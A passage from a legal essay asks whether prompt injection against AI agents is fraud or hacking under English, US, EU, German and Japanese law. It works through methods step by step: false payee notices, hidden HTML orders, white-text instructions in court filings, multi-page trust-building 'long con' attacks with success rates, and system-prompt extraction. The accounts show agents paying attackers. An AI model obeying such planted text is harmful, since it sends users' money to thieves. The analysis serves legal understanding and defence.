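The ruling does not stop people with weak controls from complaining of fraud. The Commercial Court's *Press Summary* (2025) says that it is no defence to argue that the victim should have spotted the fraud. Baker described SKAT's controls as "so flimsy as to be almost non-existent", and Shah himself had compared them to a street sign saying "please help yourself". The lack of checks mattered as evidence of what SKAT's process depended on.

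Suppose that SKAT had designed its form to make applicants declare that they had owned the shares on the relevant date, and had rejected any claim without this declaration. A lying applicant would then have deceived SKAT even if Nielsen had approved every signed form without checking it. The German court that acquitted the contactless-card robber of computer fraud also drew conclusions from a missing check, but it said that the bank had accepted the risk of misuse, whereas Baker's reasoning did not depend on SKAT having accepted a risk.

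SKAT probably also hurt its case by not alleging that applicants had stated they were entitled to a refund, or had implied they were acting honestly. Two of its officials said in their witness statements that SKAT trusted people to do the right thing. Baker did not accept that the system worked this way, and he observed that such general trust cannot replace reliance on the particular statements a claimant alleges.

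Courts in other countries have reached decisions more favourable to SKAT. A federal jury in New York awarded it $500 million against other parties involved in some of the trading, and in 2024 a Danish court sentenced Shah to 12 years in prison for fraud. Baker treated these decisions as inadmissible, because an English court must reach its own view of the facts, and the claims and evidence abroad may have differed.

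Shah's appeal against the Danish conviction began in November 2026. His lawyer is relying on the English judgment, and the court expects to rule in spring 2027, according to B.T.'s *Sanjay Shahs forsvar har nyt kort på hånden i ankesag* (2026). SKAT is appealing in England, where the Court of Appeal will hear the case from 9 to 16 March 2027, according to B.T.'s *Nyt i Sanjay Shah-sagen* (2026). To succeed, SKAT must overturn both of Baker's grounds. If the appeal judges agree that the papers did not contain the alleged statements, they can dismiss the appeal without addressing systemic reliance.

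### From a clerk to an AI agent

No AI took part in the Danish refunds, and no computer decided which claims to pay. Commentators have extended the case to AI by inference. The law firm Dechert's *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (2026) describes SKAT's system as largely automated, which does not match the judgment's account of Nielsen. It also says that the "inadequacy" of an AI system will defeat a claim, which goes too far for the reason the court gave in its own summary. Dechert's main advice is sounder. A business that wants to sue over a tricked AI system will need to explain how the system works and show that its design relied on the false information.

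An owner therefore has to show what the system was built to depend on. This was easy in *Renault*, because the discount depended on a code that meant something specific. It was harder for SKAT, because its process depended on receiving a form and a credit advice with consistent figures, and the traders did send those. The owner of the relay in the Peraire-Bueno case would have the same problem, because the relay never checked the fields that the brothers had filled with zeros.

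With ordinary software, an engineer can point to the line of code that makes a payment depend on a particular entry. A language model's behaviour comes from training instead, and nobody wrote a line of code that makes the household's shopping agent pay a new account when a web page gives one. Dechert warns that owners of such "black box" systems may be unable to prove reliance.

Some of the design is still in writing, however. The deployer may have instructed the agent to pay only the account that the seller gives, or programmed a separate check that blocks a payment if the payee's name and account do not match. Either rule works much like Baker's compulsory tick. The instruction, for example, shows that somebody expected sellers to state their accounts truthfully and made payment depend on it.

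The owner can also run the agent again. If the deployer kept a record of everything the agent received, an engineer can replay the task many times with the false notice and many times without it. This closely matches the legal question, which is what would have happened without the lie. If the agent pays the thief's account in 90 runs out of 100 with the notice and in none without it, there is little doubt that the notice caused the payment. The test of an email assistant on pairs of messages differing in a single clause used much the same method. Nobody could rerun Nielsen's decision, and the judge found his account of his own thinking unreliable.

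Mixed attacks would give less clear results. Suppose the page contains both the false notice and an order to pay at once, and the agent still pays the thief in 60 runs out of 100 when an engineer removes only the notice. Then about two-thirds of the payments would have happened without the lie. If the agent pays with probability *p* when the lie is present and *q* when it is not, and the lie never stops a payment that would otherwise have happened, the chance that the lie made the difference to a particular payment is 1 − *q*/*p*. Civil courts decide whether something is more likely than not, so on this approach the owner would win only if *p* were more than twice *q*. That would reward an attacker for adding an order to the lie, and a court might avoid it by holding that the order itself implied a false statement. A court might also be reluctant to decide a case on percentages alone.

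A replay shows how the agent behaves, but not why anyone designed it to behave that way. Seymour's condition in *Renault* was about behaviour, namely whether the machine would have processed correct information differently. Baker's account also requires that the designers made the system respond as it does because they expected a certain statement. An attacker could argue that nobody at the developer or the deployer ever thought about notices of changed bank accounts, and the household certainly did not.

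A court should probably not accept that argument. Developers train shopping agents to use what they read about sellers, prices and payment details, which makes sense only if they expect most of it to be true. This expectation is more general than the one behind a compulsory tick, but it covers the notice. The inference in favour of fraud victims should also help. Baker held that strong evidence of SKAT's indifference had defeated that inference, but a household that asked its agent to pay a particular seller has shown none.

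An owner who knows that agents are sometimes tricked can still rely on a particular statement being true, just as a shopkeeper who knows that forged banknotes are in circulation still relies on each note being real. The attacker might object that everyone knows the risk, since OpenAI has said that prompt injection may never be fully solved. But SKAT lost because it knew that its forms did not state the relevant facts, which is different from knowing that some statements will be false.

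Getting the evidence may be harder than making the argument. The deployer or the developer will usually hold the records, the developer may have withdrawn that version of the model, and the attacker may have changed the page. A court is less likely to hold missing design evidence against a household that never had access to it than against a tax authority that chose not to call its own officials. A court would have less sympathy for a business that deploys its own agents, so such a business has good reason to keep its instructions, test results and a full record of each task.

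None of this helps if the attacker made no statement. If "I claim a refund" does not assert that a refund is due, "pay this account" is unlikely to assert that a payment is due. Two points in the Commercial Court's judgment might still help an owner. Courts ask what a reasonable recipient with the real recipient's known characteristics would understand from a message, so a court may hold an attacker who writes for an AI agent to the meaning that such an agent would take from the text. Baker also noted that a person can be liable for words meant to convey something false, even if a reasonable recipient would not have understood them that way. SKAT did not argue this, so he did not need to explore it.

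## Is prompt injection hacking?

Hacking offences mostly depend on whether someone was authorised to use a computer. They don't require a false statement, so they may help a prosecutor when an attacker gave an agent an order rather than lying to it.

The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), section 1030 of title 18 of the United States Code. It punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization", or who "exceeds authorized access", and obtains information that way. Another offence covers anyone who knowingly gains such access with intent to defraud and obtains something of value. A separate offence, which does not require access, applies to anyone who knowingly transmits a "program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally damages a computer without authorisation. The Act protects nearly every computer connected to the internet.

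Victims can also sue, but usually only if they lost at least $5,000 within a year. The household whose shopping agent paid a stranger lost exactly that much, but the stolen money may not count as loss. The Act defines loss mainly as the cost of responding to the offence and repairing what it damaged, and the Supreme Court said in 2021 that the definition focuses on technological harm.

### Gates up or down

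*Van Buren v. United States* is the Supreme Court's leading decision on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a licence plate database in return for money. His login entitled him to use the database, but his department allowed searches only for police work. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because a person exceeds authorised access only by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files, folders or databases.

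The Court called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a system, or a given area within it. If the gate is up, entering for a bad reason is not hacking. The majority feared that any other reading would make it a crime to break an employer's computer policy by reading the news at work. The Court left open whether a gate must be technical, like a password screen, or can also be a rule in a contract.

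### Talking a chatbot past its restrictions

Scholars had already asked how the Act applies to people who manipulate AI without breaking into anything. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) concluded that the answer was unclear, and that this uncertainty was dangerous because prosecutors might overreach. *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, 2024) examined how the Act applies to different kinds of prompt injection.

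The law professor Ido Kilovaty takes a firmer position in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (2024), arguing that a chatbot's restrictions are a gate in the *Van Buren* sense. Code determines what the chatbot may produce, so a user who deliberately gets around that code has accessed the computer without authorisation. The user also obtains information, whether the chatbot retrieves it from storage or writes it on the spot. A string of odd symbols added to the end of a request to defeat the restrictions is evidence that the user acted intentionally.

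Kilovaty acknowledges a difficulty based on a distinction drawn by Orin Kerr, a leading scholar of computer crime, between code that is a real barrier and code that is only a speed bump. Kerr says that only bypassing a real barrier should be a crime. In 2024, a little persuasion was enough to get past many chatbots' restrictions. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's restrictions hold against all but a tiny fraction of attacks, which makes them look more like a barrier. But it would be odd if the legality of typing the same sentence depended on how well the model resists attacks.

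A more serious problem is identifying what the gate closes off. *Van Buren* concerned areas of a computer that a person may not enter. A user who coaxes a chatbot into explaining how to steal a car, after it first refused, has not opened a forbidden folder. Kilovaty's point about generated text shows that the user obtained information, but not that it came from somewhere off limits. Also, much of what Kilovaty calls "hard-coded" restriction is a tendency that developers instil through training.

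Courts have been reluctant to punish people who merely find a surprising input. In *United States v. Kane* (2015), a man discovered that pressing a poker machine's buttons in a certain order made it declare him the winner. According to Calo and colleagues, the court accepted that the machine was a protected computer but refused to apply the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because the player had not circumvented any security.

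Kilovaty's argument works better when a user extracts something that the operator keeps hidden, such as the system prompt (the standing instructions that a deployer gives a model). For example, OpenEvidence, which offers a medical chatbot to doctors, alleges in its *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) that Louis Mullie, a co-founder of its competitor Pathway, made dozens of attempts to obtain its system prompt, some of them disguised as questions about drugs. It also alleges that he had registered with the professional identification number of someone in Florida. OpenEvidence sued under the CFAA and for theft of trade secrets, among other claims.

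Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) described a single 15-minute chat in which the chatbot kept replying that the question was outside its scope. Mullie, a Canadian doctor, had no American identification number but had given his real name and email address. Pathway argued that the Act does not cover public websites, and that he had obtained no protected information anyway. It added that OpenEvidence's own staff had used invalid numbers to test Pathway's product.

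The number may have been better evidence of hacking than the prompts. Anybody could use a limited version of OpenEvidence, but full access was reserved for health professionals, so a false credential might have bypassed an access restriction. The court never decided the point. OpenEvidence dropped the case in October 2025 because Doximity, another company it was suing, had bought Pathway. OpenEvidence planned to pursue the allegations in the Doximity case, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025).

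Trade secret law may suit these cases better, because it does not require the user to have bypassed an access barrier. It prohibits acquiring a secret by "improper means" but allows reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it functions. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) reports that no court has definitively decided whether prompt injection is improper means or reverse engineering. Bush and Gray expect courts to call it improper, because the user deceives the system into disclosing what its designers told it to withhold. An owner would still have to show that the prompt was a valuable secret, and Pathway pointed out that Anthropic publishes its system prompts.

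### The attacker who never logs in

The thief in the shopping example is not a user of the household's agent, and Khanna argues that this leaves a gap in the CFAA. The thief writes on their own web page, which they are entitled to do. The agent is allowed to read the page, and it pays with the household's login. Nobody has therefore exceeded their authorised access.

This describes the login correctly, but it also applies to much ordinary malware. A person who opens an infected attachment runs the attacker's program with their own permissions, and the attacker never enters a password. Few people would say that the attacker stayed outside the computer. The important question is who was using the computer when the program ran, and a recent case about shopping agents bears on it.

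Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an AI agent called the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon for its user. It takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its agents out. In March 2026 a federal district court ordered Perplexity to stop, holding that it probably needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. The court relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which Power Ventures had kept using Facebook's computers with users' consent after Facebook told it to stop.

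The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set the order aside in August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) wrote that the Act applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person". On the evidence so far, the person accessing Amazon was the customer. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, and sending instructions to the Assistant did not by itself count as entering Amazon's computers. He worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary customers accomplices to a federal crime. The court left the ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

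Amazon also complained that the Assistant hid that it was an AI agent. Browsers normally send websites a short label called a user-agent string, and Perplexity had chosen not to use one that would reveal this. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the label after Amazon blocked the Assistant. The appeals court did not have to decide whether this concealment made any access unauthorised, because it found that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers.

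Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, argues that it did not. The customer's password remained valid and Amazon blocked their choice of software, so Wu sees the block as a contract term written in code. That is a reasonable account of the customer's rights, but a technical block is more like a gate than a written policy is, and deliberately evading one is closer to what most people mean by hacking.

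A broad reading of the Ninth Circuit's decision would help a thief, because if the user is always the one who accesses a website through an agent, the household accessed its own account and paid the stranger itself. But Smith limited the ruling to the evidence in the case and left open whether Perplexity could control the Assistant in a way that made Perplexity itself the one accessing the website. A court could ask the same question about an attacker who takes control of an agent.

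Wu suggests that a court should ask whose task the agent was carrying out. Wu designed this test for companies that provide agents, but it fits this situation too. An agent that carries out the household's task has the household's permission, but someone who diverts the agent to their own purpose does not inherit that permission. An agent that obeys an order to pay a thief is carrying out the thief's task. If the agent is only a tool, then the thief used it to enter the household's account without permission.

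Federal criminal law offers another way to reach this result. Under section 2(b) of title 18, a person who wilfully "causes an act to be done" is as guilty as if they had done it themselves, provided that doing it directly would have been a crime. Prosecutors use this rule against people who commit crimes through an innocent intermediary, such as an employee who unknowingly files a false document. If the thief had logged into the household's account and made the payment, that would have been access without authorisation. The text of the rule does not require the intermediary to be a person or to have a guilty mind, so the agent's lack of criminal intent does not matter.

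This argument could also make ordinary fraud count as hacking. A thief who tricks a human customer into making a bank transfer has also caused someone to use the customer's account, but lawyers call that fraud, not hacking. The best way to limit the argument is to distinguish planted instructions from false statements. An agent that relies on a false notice about the seller's bank account is still carrying out the household's request to pay the seller, whereas an agent that follows a hidden instruction has abandoned that task. The altered photograph is closer to a hidden instruction, because its pixels give the agent no reason to pay anyone.

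Under this approach, hacking law would apply most easily to the two attacks that are hardest to fit under fraud law. No American court appears to have adopted the approach, and courts must resolve real ambiguity in the CFAA in the defendant's favour.

### Commands that cause damage

The transmission offence doesn't require proof of access, so it avoids the argument about gates. Khanna doubts that a charge would work, questioning whether ordinary language is a "program, information, code, or command", and whether someone who posts text on a page has knowingly transmitted it to a particular computer.

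Khanna's first doubt is weak, because a planted instruction is information in any ordinary sense, and a court could easily call it a command. Calo and colleagues describe how broadly judges have read the provision. In *United States v. Mitra*, a court applied it to a radio signal that disrupted a police emergency system. In *Fink v. Time Warner Cable*, another court held that the transmitted information need not be malicious. Khanna's other doubt, about the chain of events between the page and the agent's action, has more force, but malware placed on a website also depends on someone's computer fetching it.

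The harder element is damage, which under the Act means harming the "integrity or availability" of a computer system or of the programs and data on it. Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, applied this definition to eight kinds of attack on machine learning. They thought that altering an input to get a wrong answer, for example by adding noise to an X-ray, does not cause damage, because the system gives one bad result and remains intact. But they thought "reprogramming" a system would count. In their example, researchers sent specially designed queries to a program built to classify images and made it count squares instead.

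On that analysis, the altered photograph in the shopping example would not damage the agent, while the planted instruction might, because it makes the agent do a job nobody gave it. That distinction is hard to defend, since both attacks redirect the same payment and neither changes the model, which works normally afterwards. It makes more sense to look at what the agent does next. Khanna cites planted instructions to delete backup files, and an agent that obeyed them would plainly cause damage. After the $5,000 payment, by contrast, the household's files are intact and its bank balance correctly shows that the money has gone. The transmission offence therefore fills the gap much better for sabotage than for theft.

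Reading "damage" broadly enough to cover the theft would also bring in conduct that few people want to punish. Calo and colleagues imagine a businessman who defaces stop signs so that a competitor's driverless cars misread them as speed limit signs. A judge would be tempted to call this hacking, because someone could die. But if the businessman has transmitted damaging information, it is hard to explain why a traveller who wears make-up designed to confuse an airport's face recognition cameras has not, since both feed a machine a misleading image.

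### How far prompt injection resembles SQL injection

Khanna and Kilovaty both compare prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack that everyone accepts is hacking. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If a careless programmer builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor types into a search box, an attacker can type characters that end the search term and begin a new command, such as one to display every customer's password. Kerr calls SQL injection "unauthorized and illegal" because it violates shared expectations about how people may get information from a server.

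The comparison with SQL injection is a good answer to the defence that the agent had permission to pay. Someone who uses SQL injection also types into a box that is open to the public, and the database runs the command because the website's own software passes it on with the website's permissions. If that does not excuse the attacker, a household agent's permission to pay should not excuse a thief.

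But SQL's strict grammar determines what is a search term and what is a command. The attacker breaks out of the place reserved for search terms, and an engineer can point to the character where it happened. A language model, as Bush and Gray note, has no such reliable separation between instructions and outside text. It processes a planted instruction in the same way as the rest of the page, and the boundary that the instruction crosses exists in the deployer's intentions and the model's training. A lawyer who wants to call that boundary a gate has to rely on what everyone understood the text was for.

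The direction of the attack also differs, because an SQL attacker sends input to the victim's server, while the household's agent comes to the thief's page. A database command in a search box rarely has an innocent purpose, but web pages are full of instructions to readers, such as "buy now" or "subscribe". Khanna's own essay begins with an instruction to any AI reading it to find the article insightful. In form this is a planted instruction, but nobody would want to prosecute Khanna for the joke.

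In August 2026 a Connecticut judge dealt with a more serious example without using hacking law. Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself, had filed court papers with white text on a white background that instructed any AI reviewing them to agree with his arguments. The judge noticed the odd gaps while reading on paper. According to Bush and Gray, the judge compared the hidden text to a secret message to the court that the other side could not answer, and took away Elliott's right to file electronically. The court could rely on its own rules about good faith, but a household has no such rules to enforce against a stranger, so it needs the comparison with SQL injection more. That comparison is strongest when the text is hidden from human readers and contains an instruction, such as to make a payment, that no legitimate page would contain.

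### The UK's Computer Misuse Act

English law is easier to apply to the thief because its test is consent rather than gates. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits the basic offence by making a computer do something to get access that the person knows is unauthorised. Access includes using a program, which a person can do by making a computer carry out one of the program's functions. A thief whose text makes the household's agent issue a payment command has arguably done that. The intent need not be directed at any particular computer, so it does not matter that the thief did not know whose agent would read the page.

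Access is unauthorised if the person is not entitled to control it and lacks the consent of someone who is. The thief will argue that the household consented by sending its agent to read web pages. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had sent about five million emails to a company that had dismissed him. The High Court held that the owner of a computer that receives email normally consents to receiving it, but that this consent does not cover messages sent to disrupt the system. A court could similarly hold that a household's consent to its agent reading product pages does not extend to strangers operating the agent.

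Section 3 covers unauthorised acts in relation to a computer by someone who intends to impair the operation of a program or the reliability of data, or is reckless about doing so. The impairment can be temporary, which removes much of the difficulty with "damage" in the American statute. An agent that obeys a thief during one payment is arguably impaired for that time, even if it works perfectly afterwards. The same reasoning covers the altered photograph. It is less certain that section 3 covers the false notice, but if the notice appears to come from the seller, prosecutors could rely on the *Yarimaka* ruling that giving a computer false information about who sent something affects the reliability of its data.

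The maximum sentence is ten years under section 3 and two years under section 1, and unauthorised access with intent to commit a further serious offence, such as theft, carries up to five years. English courts do not appear to have applied any of these offences to prompt injection. If courts read the offences this broadly, the requirement that defendants know they lack authority would have to protect people who write ordinary advertisements that agents happen to follow.

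### The European Union's rules

Directive 2013/40 on attacks against information systems requires EU countries to make certain attacks on computers a crime. It sets a minimum, so national law can go further. Under its illegal access provision, states must punish people who intentionally access all or part of a system "without right" by infringing a security measure. A prosecutor would therefore face a version of Kilovaty's problem, having to show that a model's trained resistance to planted instructions is a security measure. This would be easier to argue if the deployer had installed a separate filter to detect injections and the thief had disguised the text to get past it.

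The directive's other main offences fit the $5,000 payment poorly. Interfering with a system means seriously hindering or interrupting its functioning, and one wrong payment hardly does that. Interfering with data means damaging, deleting, altering or suppressing it, or making it inaccessible. The payment changes the bank's records, but through an order that the bank processed normally. An agent that deleted the household's files on a thief's instructions would be a much clearer case of interfering with data.

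Another EU law, Directive 2019/713 on payment fraud, comes closer to covering the thief's hidden order. It requires states to punish anyone who intentionally causes a transfer of money by entering or transmitting computer data without right, or by interfering with a system, if the transfer causes someone an unlawful loss and the offender intends an unlawful gain. The hidden order fits that description even if it breaks no security measure and damages no computer. But it is unclear whether publishing text on one's own page, for other people's agents to read, counts as entering or transmitting data "without right".

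## Is prompt injection fraud?

A thief who posts a false notice about the seller's bank account, and so gets the household's agent to send $5,000, has very probably committed fraud in England, Germany, Japan and the United States. If the thief instead posted an instruction to pay, whether it was fraud depends on how they presented the instruction. If they altered a photograph, they may not have committed fraud.

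The table applies four criminal tests and the English civil claim for deceit. Planted instructions have two columns because an instruction with a forged sign of authority, such as a fake message from the user, is much easier to call a lie than one that simply appears in the page. No court has applied any of these tests to an AI agent. Answers marked "Untested" also have no close precedent involving ordinary software.

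| Test | False notice | Order with forged authority | Bare order | Altered photograph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English Fraud Act, section 2(5) | Yes: an express false representation | Probably: implies authority, like a stolen PIN | Doubtful: asserts nothing (untested) | Probably not: no representation (untested) |
| German computer fraud, clerk test | Yes: incorrect data | Probably: like using a stolen card and PIN | Doubtful: a clerk would ignore it (untested) | Doubtful: a clerk would see only an oven (untested) |
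| Japanese computer fraud | Probably: false information | Probably: false information or a wrongful command | Probably: a wrongful command (untested) | Possibly: through the payment order it triggers (untested) |
| US wire fraud | Yes: could change where the money goes | Probably: a false identity is a false pretence | Doubtful after *Eisenberg* (untested) | Doubtful: nothing false (untested) |
| English deceit, by what the system was built to depend on | Probably: a shopping agent depends on sellers' details | Probably: like a compulsory tick (untested) | Probably not: the agent should ignore it (untested) | Probably not: no statement (untested) |

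### False notices

The notice about the new account is a false statement of fact. In England, section 2(5) removes the need for a human reader. In Germany, the notice falls under the "incorrect data" variant of computer fraud. LG Nürnberg-Fürth put the vaccination doctor's allegedly false bills under that variant rather than under unauthorised use, so a prosecutor can avoid the dispute about what "unauthorised" means. The clerk test is not much of an obstacle, because a human buyer might well have paid too.

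Japanese prosecutors would call the notice false information, but they must also prove that there is a false record of property rights on a computer that someone else uses for business. A household's shopping agent may not be such a computer. The bank's computer is one, and its records now show that the thief acquired money meant for the seller. A defence lawyer could answer that the record is accurate because the payment did come from the household's account.

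In the United States, the notice is material even under the reasoning that freed the Peraire-Bueno brothers, because it can change where the money goes. In a civil claim, the household would have to show that its agent's design depended on sellers giving true payment details. It is hard to see how a shopping agent could work otherwise.

Thieves already post statements of this kind. The security firm Zscaler found a website that posed as software documentation and told coding agents they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error. When Zscaler tested its own agent on the attackers' pages with 26 models, four paid, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. A Zscaler director suggested to SC Media that the thieves kept the price low to stay within agents' spending limits. The attackers' cryptocurrency wallet had received some payments,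 but none was for the amount the site requested. The small sum would not prevent a conviction under the English Act, but in China a single payment would fall far below the threshold for ordinary fraud.

### The long con

Much of the recent evidence suggests that lying to an agent works better than giving it orders. In *The Long Con on the Web*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested a swindle in which a website first earns an agent's trust. The site's first five pages help with the agent's task, and the agent can check that each piece of advice works. The sixth page presents a harmful request as the next step.

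The experiment used 56 simulated workplaces, combining eight kinds of office task with seven kinds of harm. In one, the agent was handling bills, and the attacker used the site to try to make it change a payee's account and release the payment. The agent could always finish its task without the harmful step. Xu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the simulated company's server recorded the harmful change, and they gave the attacker up to two attempts at each workplace.

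OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, took the harmful step in 48 of the 56 workplaces (85.7%). The rates were 67.9% for ZCode with GLM-5.3-Flash and 60.7% for QwenCode with Qwen3.7-Plus. None of these is among the strongest models of late 2026, but a newer model isn't always safer. The older GLM-5.1 took the harmful step only 25.0% of the time. Four established injection methods, used without helpful pages beforehand, averaged between 19.6% and 32.1% across the three agents.

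Both the helpful pages and the lies contributed to the attack's success. When Xu and colleagues removed the five helpful pages, the success rate against Codex fell to 25.0%. When they restored those pages but left out the false claim that a policy required the harmful step, it fell to 12.5% (7 of 56 workplaces). ZCode depended less on that claim, and the rate against it fell only to 41.0%.

The five helpful pages are true, so they contain no false representation, though they would be good evidence of a plan. The sixth page's claim that company policy requires a payment is an ordinary false statement of fact, and a prosecutor could charge it as fraud, like the false notice about the bank account. If thieves need such statements to succeed, the gap in fraud law is narrower in practice than in theory.

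The experiment does not show that attackers always need false statements. The version without the policy claim still contained invented deadlines and threatened losses, so it did not test a bare order. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that used almost no express falsehood. An email added a task to the user's list, which was to change the emergency contact to a person the attacker chose. A message on Slack, a workplace chat service, added a second task, which was to send a deposit to the emergency contact. A calendar note asked the agent to work through the list, and the agent paid the attacker. The paper reports that agents resisted attacks better in financial settings such as PayPal than in email and calendars, and this attack started where agents are weaker and ended with a payment.

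### When an order implies authority

The instruction "pay this account" asserts nothing by itself, so a prosecutor in England, and probably in the United States, must identify a statement that it implies. The obvious one is that the sender is entitled to give the instruction.

The English Act allows for that argument, because section 2(5) covers implied statements, such as the one a thief makes by entering a stolen PIN. Mr Justice Baker's ruling in the Danish tax case counts against it. If "I claim a refund" does not imply that a refund is due, an order may not imply that the person giving it has the right to do so.

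The difference is who normally uses the channel. Banks give PINs only to cardholders, so someone who enters one poses as a cardholder. Anybody could fill in the Danish form, whether or not SKAT owed them money. By this standard, an order implies authority when the attacker puts it in a form or place that the system reserves for people with authority. An email thread with a forged message from the user, the most common trick in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiments, would qualify. So would a label imitating the system's operator. The calendar note attack probably qualifies too, because people expect entries in their own calendars and task lists to come from themselves or colleagues.

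An order in a stranger's web page would not amount to a claim of authority over the reader. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes the live page behind the $5,000 PayPal example. The order was in an HTML comment, which is part of a page's code that browsers do not display. Many web pages include requests for money, and readers do not take a "donate" button as a sign that the request comes from their employer.

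Judge Walter Spader of Connecticut, who sanctioned Matthew Elliott for hiding instructions in his court papers, came close to saying that every planted instruction is an impersonation. He wrote that the person hiding a command wants the system to treat it "as though it had come from the system's operator", according to Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*. A prosecutor would quote this, but it describes the result that the person hiding the command hopes for, not a claim that person makes. Someone who shouts "stop" at a stranger's dog hopes it will obey as if its owner had spoken, but hasn't claimed to be the owner. It is also unclear whether an agent that obeys a planted instruction has mistaken its source, since it may identify the source correctly and still do what the text says.

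American prosecutors could also argue that a stranger who gives the household's agent a command implies that they have the authority to do so, because the agent is supposed to take commands only from the household. Judge Subramanian found no false statement in Avraham Eisenberg's commands to Mango Markets, but that platform took commands from any customer. Judge Matsumoto's ruling on the baseball bets also helps prosecutors, because it accepts that conduct can carry an implied claim. However, the gamblers in that case had agreed to terms that gave their bets a meaning, while a thief who posts on their own website has agreed to no terms. A seller on a marketplace that bans instructions to AI agents would be in a weaker position, because posting a listing there implies that it follows the rules. The lie would then be to the marketplace, although the household would lose the money.

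The civil test separates the two kinds of order most sharply. Engineers build agents to treat text marked as the user's differently from text found on a web page, so the design depends on those marks being genuine. A forged mark therefore resembles the compulsory tick in Baker's example. But if the developer trained the agent to ignore orders on web pages, its design doesn't depend on them, and the agent failed by obeying. A household could hardly claim to have relied on an order its agent was supposed to disregard.

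Under Japan's offence, the prosecutor does not have to identify a statement, because the offence also covers wrongful commands. A hidden order to send money to a stranger is a wrongful command, given what the household uses its agent for. If the agent's computer does not count as one used for business, the prosecutor can argue that the thief used the agent to give a wrongful command to the bank's computer. It is still unclear whether the bank's record is false.

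### Hidden text as concealment

Hiding the instruction looks dishonest whatever the instruction means, so a prosecutor might treat the concealment itself as the deception. On that view, the attacker implies that the page contains only what it appears to contain.

This was essentially Judge Spader's reasoning in *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*. Elliott had sued the company over alleged privacy violations and discrimination. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he filed a motion containing instructions in white, 3-point type. In them, he told any AI to agree and to help reverse a clerk's refusal to enter a default against the company. After the court ordered him to explain himself, he hid more text, including a greeting that said he hoped nobody could see it.

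In the decision of 6 August, Spader wrote that the integrity of a court filing depends on the premise that "what the reader sees is what the filer wrote". Under sections 4-2(b) and 4-9 of the Connecticut Practice Book, anyone who files a document promises good faith, and Spader found that the hidden text broke that promise (Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings*). The state had amended these rules in June to deal with AI, but Ifrah Law notes that the changes concerned invented citations and similar errors. The judge therefore also relied on the duty to be candid with the court and on the court's inherent power to protect its own proceedings. Elliott must now bring his filings to the clerk's office on paper, but the judge did not fine him, and his lawsuit continues.

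Brazilian courts have been harsher. In May 2026 a labour court in Parauapebas, Pará, fined two lawyers for a hidden command. The fine was 10% of the value of the claim, according to Bush and Gray. OAB-MT, a state branch of the Brazilian bar, describes the decision as the country's first public precedent, and Spader cited it for comparison.

A regional labour court in Bahia, the Tribunal Regional do Trabalho da 5ª Região, dealt with a similar case soon afterwards. A worker's lawyer had ended an appeal with an invisible instruction to grant everything it asked for. The court's AI tool flagged part of the sentence as an anomalous command, and a staff member found the rest by pasting the text into Microsoft Word. The court fined the lawyer 10% of the value of the case plus 30,000 reais. Two of the three judges refused to punish the client, who had taken no part in it. The court then decided the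 appeal on its merits and awarded the worker overtime. It also asked the federal police to investigate the lawyer for possible procedural fraud or intrusion into a computer device, so a Brazilian criminal court may have to decide which offence, if any, fits a planted instruction.

These rulings do not apply easily to the thief's web page. Someone who files a court document owes the court a duty of candour, which a website owner does not owe to a visiting agent. The English Fraud Act has a separate offence of dishonestly failing to disclose information, but it applies only to people with a legal duty to disclose. Hidden text is also common and often useful. Web pages carry hidden descriptions of pictures for blind visitors, and Bush and Gray warn lawyers that scanned documents can contain legitimate hidden text.

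It is also hard to say who is deceived. The agent receives the hidden order in full. The order is concealed from the household, if anyone there opens the page, and from whoever might have taken the page down. Their ignorance lets the scheme continue but does not cause the payment. That may be enough for American wire fraud, which punishes the scheme. In England, prosecutors would have to say that the thief intended to profit *by* implying that the page was ordinary. They could argue this, since a visible order might soon have been removed, but it is an indirect way to describe what the thief did.

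### A clerk who would have ignored the order

The German test produces an odd result for bare orders. Suppose a human assistant shopping online for the household's oven found an order in a page's code to send $5,000 to a stranger. The assistant would ignore it. If the test is whether the same trick would have worked on a person, a thief who used it on an AI agent did not commit computer fraud, because the machine was easier to fool than a person. Yet the legislature created the offence to protect people who had replaced clerks with machines.

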